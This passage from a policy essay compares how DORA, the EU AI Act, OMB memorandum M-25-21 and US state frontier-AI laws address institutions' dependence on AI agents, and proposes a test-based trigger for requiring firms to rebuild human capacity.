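The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU law that comes closest to requiring a way out of dependence on AI agents, though it was not written for AI. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a tested plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

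DORA has no equivalent of the AI Act's Article 111. It covers contracts signed before it applied, so many firms had to renegotiate theirs. Handling claims is very likely an important function for an insurer, so if the imaginary claims office were in the EU, DORA would probably cover its agent, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties would not.

The World Bank's *Business continuity and exit strategies* says supervisors may ask for an exit plan while a firm is still vetting a supplier, before the firm depends on it. It also describes draft guidance on cloud services from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. The ECB expected banks to keep an up-to-date list of qualified alternatives and to estimate how long a move would take.

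The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) analyses the registers in which large banks record their outsourcing contracts. Banks reported that, at the end of 2023, 82 percent of the critical functions they had outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move to another provider, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Of those, 95 percent were also difficult or impossible for the bank to take back. So about 78 percent of the outsourced critical functions (0.82 × 0.95) were difficult or impossible both to move and to take back.

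These figures cover all kinds of outsourcing, including payments and cash management, and do not measure AI agents separately. They also combine "difficult" with "impossible", and the difference between the two is large when a bank has two years to leave. The figures date from a year before DORA applied, so they describe the problem that the exit plans were supposed to solve.

There is less evidence on whether the plans have solved the problem. In March 2026 the ECB said that some banks were behind, particularly in renegotiating contracts and planning for business continuity, and that it would check their progress through on-site inspections. The consultancy KPMG reports that supervisors have already held DORA inspections in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece, and that these covered exit strategies. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) claims that early inspections often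 found plans that were too generic or untested. That is plausible, but Orbiq offers a template for such plans, so it benefits if firms believe the claim. None of these findings comes from a bank that left a critical supplier and could compare the result with its plan.

Even a good plan might not help an institution return to human work. An insurer could satisfy the rule by arranging to run an openly available model on its own servers, even if it employed no one who could process a claim unaided.

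### US agencies had to comply or stop

US federal agencies have a stricter rule. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as whether someone keeps a government benefit. For each high-impact use, an agency must:

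- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone who did not help develop it
- monitor it while it is in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public send feedback.

The memorandum covers existing systems as well as new ones. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

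After the deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, suggest that some agencies withdrew AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, about 4 percent of the total. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said it had removed non-compliant uses, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review of its one high-impact system.

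Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, so the required practices no longer applied. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system is much easier than bringing it into compliance or withdrawing it, and an agency has the most reason to reclassify a system it can't do without.

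The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not answer. Homeland Security uses some of the most controversial systems, including an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The department had been through two government shutdowns, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

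FedScoop's survey shows that a deadline can make agencies withdraw some systems, but not how hard the withdrawals were. Nobody reported how much work the four systems at Veterans Affairs had been doing or whether people took it over.

### When dependence becomes an excuse

An agency can avoid the duty to stop by granting itself a waiver. Its chief AI officer must find in writing that meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary.

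The second ground can make it easier for a poorly prepared agency to keep using an agent that fails the required tests. Suppose two agencies use agents to decide on benefit applications, and both agents fail. One agency still has enough staff to do the work by hand, so it must switch its agent off. The other let its staff go, so it has a good case for a waiver because switching its agent off would stop payments to thousands of people.

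Some provision of this kind is hard to avoid, because cutting off benefits could harm people more than a flawed agent does. A better rule would require any agency that says it depends on an agent to show each year that it is rebuilding its ability to stop using it.

Agencies have rarely used waivers so far. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver, which covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not class as high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks agencies to include waivers in their yearly reports. An increase would be one of the few public signs that agencies could no longer stop using particular systems.

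M-25-21 does little to ensure that people can still do the work. The duty to offer human review helps somewhat, because reviewers must be able to decide cases themselves. But an agency that receives 100,000 applications and 2,000 appeals a year needs reviewers only for the appeals. If each case takes equally long, that is about a fiftieth of the staff it would need to decide every application by hand. Vought only advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent supplier lock-in.

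The rule would not have covered the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks either. It excludes AI that is part of a national security system and exempts intelligence agencies from the required practices.

### State laws for AI developers

Three US states have passed laws for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the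 first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws can make a model safer before an insurer builds an agent on it. But they bind the model's developer, not the institutions that use it, so an insurer could dismiss all its claims handlers without breaking any of the three. If an incident then showed that the model was dangerous, the developer would have to tell the state within days, but the insurer might need years to rebuild its staff.

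### What sets off each duty

| | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Systems already in use | Way out it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users | Type of use, from a fixed date | Mostly exempt until redesigned | A person can interrupt the system |
| DORA | Financial firms | Importance of the function | Covered | Changing supplier or bringing the service in-house |
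| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Type of use, from a fixed date | Covered | Stopping a non-compliant use, unless waived |
| State laws | Large AI developers | Size of the developer and power of its models | Depends on the developer | None for institutions that use the models |

A calendar date is easy to enforce, but it is unrelated to how deeply any institution has embedded AI agents. On 2 December 2027, one lender may have just begun a trial while another has already lost its last experienced loan officer. Exempting systems launched before the date also encourages suppliers to launch early.

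A developer's size is an even worse measure of how much its customers depend on it. An agent from a company with 20 employees may be harder to remove than one from OpenAI, especially if no other company sells anything similar.

The type of use is a poor guide to how hard an agent would be to remove, though it is a better guide to how much harm the agent's mistakes could do. Institutions can depend heavily on AI for dull work, such as answering the telephone, that no list of sensitive uses includes.

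### Could dependence itself be the trigger?

None of these rules takes effect because an institution is losing the ability to work without AI. DORA comes closest, in how it selects technology suppliers for direct supervision. European supervisors collect financial firms' registers of technology contracts, then assess how critical each supplier is, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The criteria include how much firms rely on the supplier for important functions and how easily they could replace it.

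In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 suppliers. They include cloud, data-centre and network companies and financial technology specialists, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that as financial firms grew more dependent on specialist AI developers, those developers were likely to come under the same supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that DORA could apply to them.

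This trigger is based on dependence, but it measures how much the financial sector depends on one company. If insurers spread their agents evenly over ten suppliers, none of the ten might be critical, even if no insurer could still process claims by hand. When the trigger is met, the supplier is supervised, which does not restore the insurers' staff.

A trigger for the institutions themselves would need a measurement that changes early enough. Let *W* be the number of weeks an office could survive without its agents, *T* the weeks it needs to train replacements, and *I* the weeks between two tests. A rule that required action when *W* fell below *T* would come too late, because by then the office could no longer rebuild in time. The rule should require action when

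*W* < *T* + *I*

In the claims office that held regular drills, *T* and *I* were both 26 weeks, so the limit would have been 52 weeks. The rule would have required the office to start training people after the second drill, when *W* was 30 and the office could still go back. A rule based on *T* alone would have required this only after the third. The 52-week rule can still fail, since *W* can fall by more than *I* between two tests. The office had no limit at its first drill, and was lucky that *W* did not fall below 26 by the second.

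Someone outside the institution would have to check the numbers. Federal agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, which gives them a temptation to choose a convenient answer. An insurer would have the same temptation if it could decide for itself how long it would survive.

What the law requires of an office that has become too dependent on its agents matters as much as how that dependence is measured. If the law ordered the office to stop using them, the order would come when stopping would do the most damage, and regulators would soon grant waivers. A more sensible law would require the office to train people and to give its agents no more work until the office passed a new test.

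Supervisors would also have to compare insurers' plans, much as they already compare technology contracts, to check whether several insurers had named the same outsourcing firm as their backup.

To spare small firms unnecessary expense, the rule could cover only the functions that DORA already treats as critical or important. Supervisors could require the exit plans for those functions to also estimate how long it would take before people could do the work without AI, and require firms to test that estimate.
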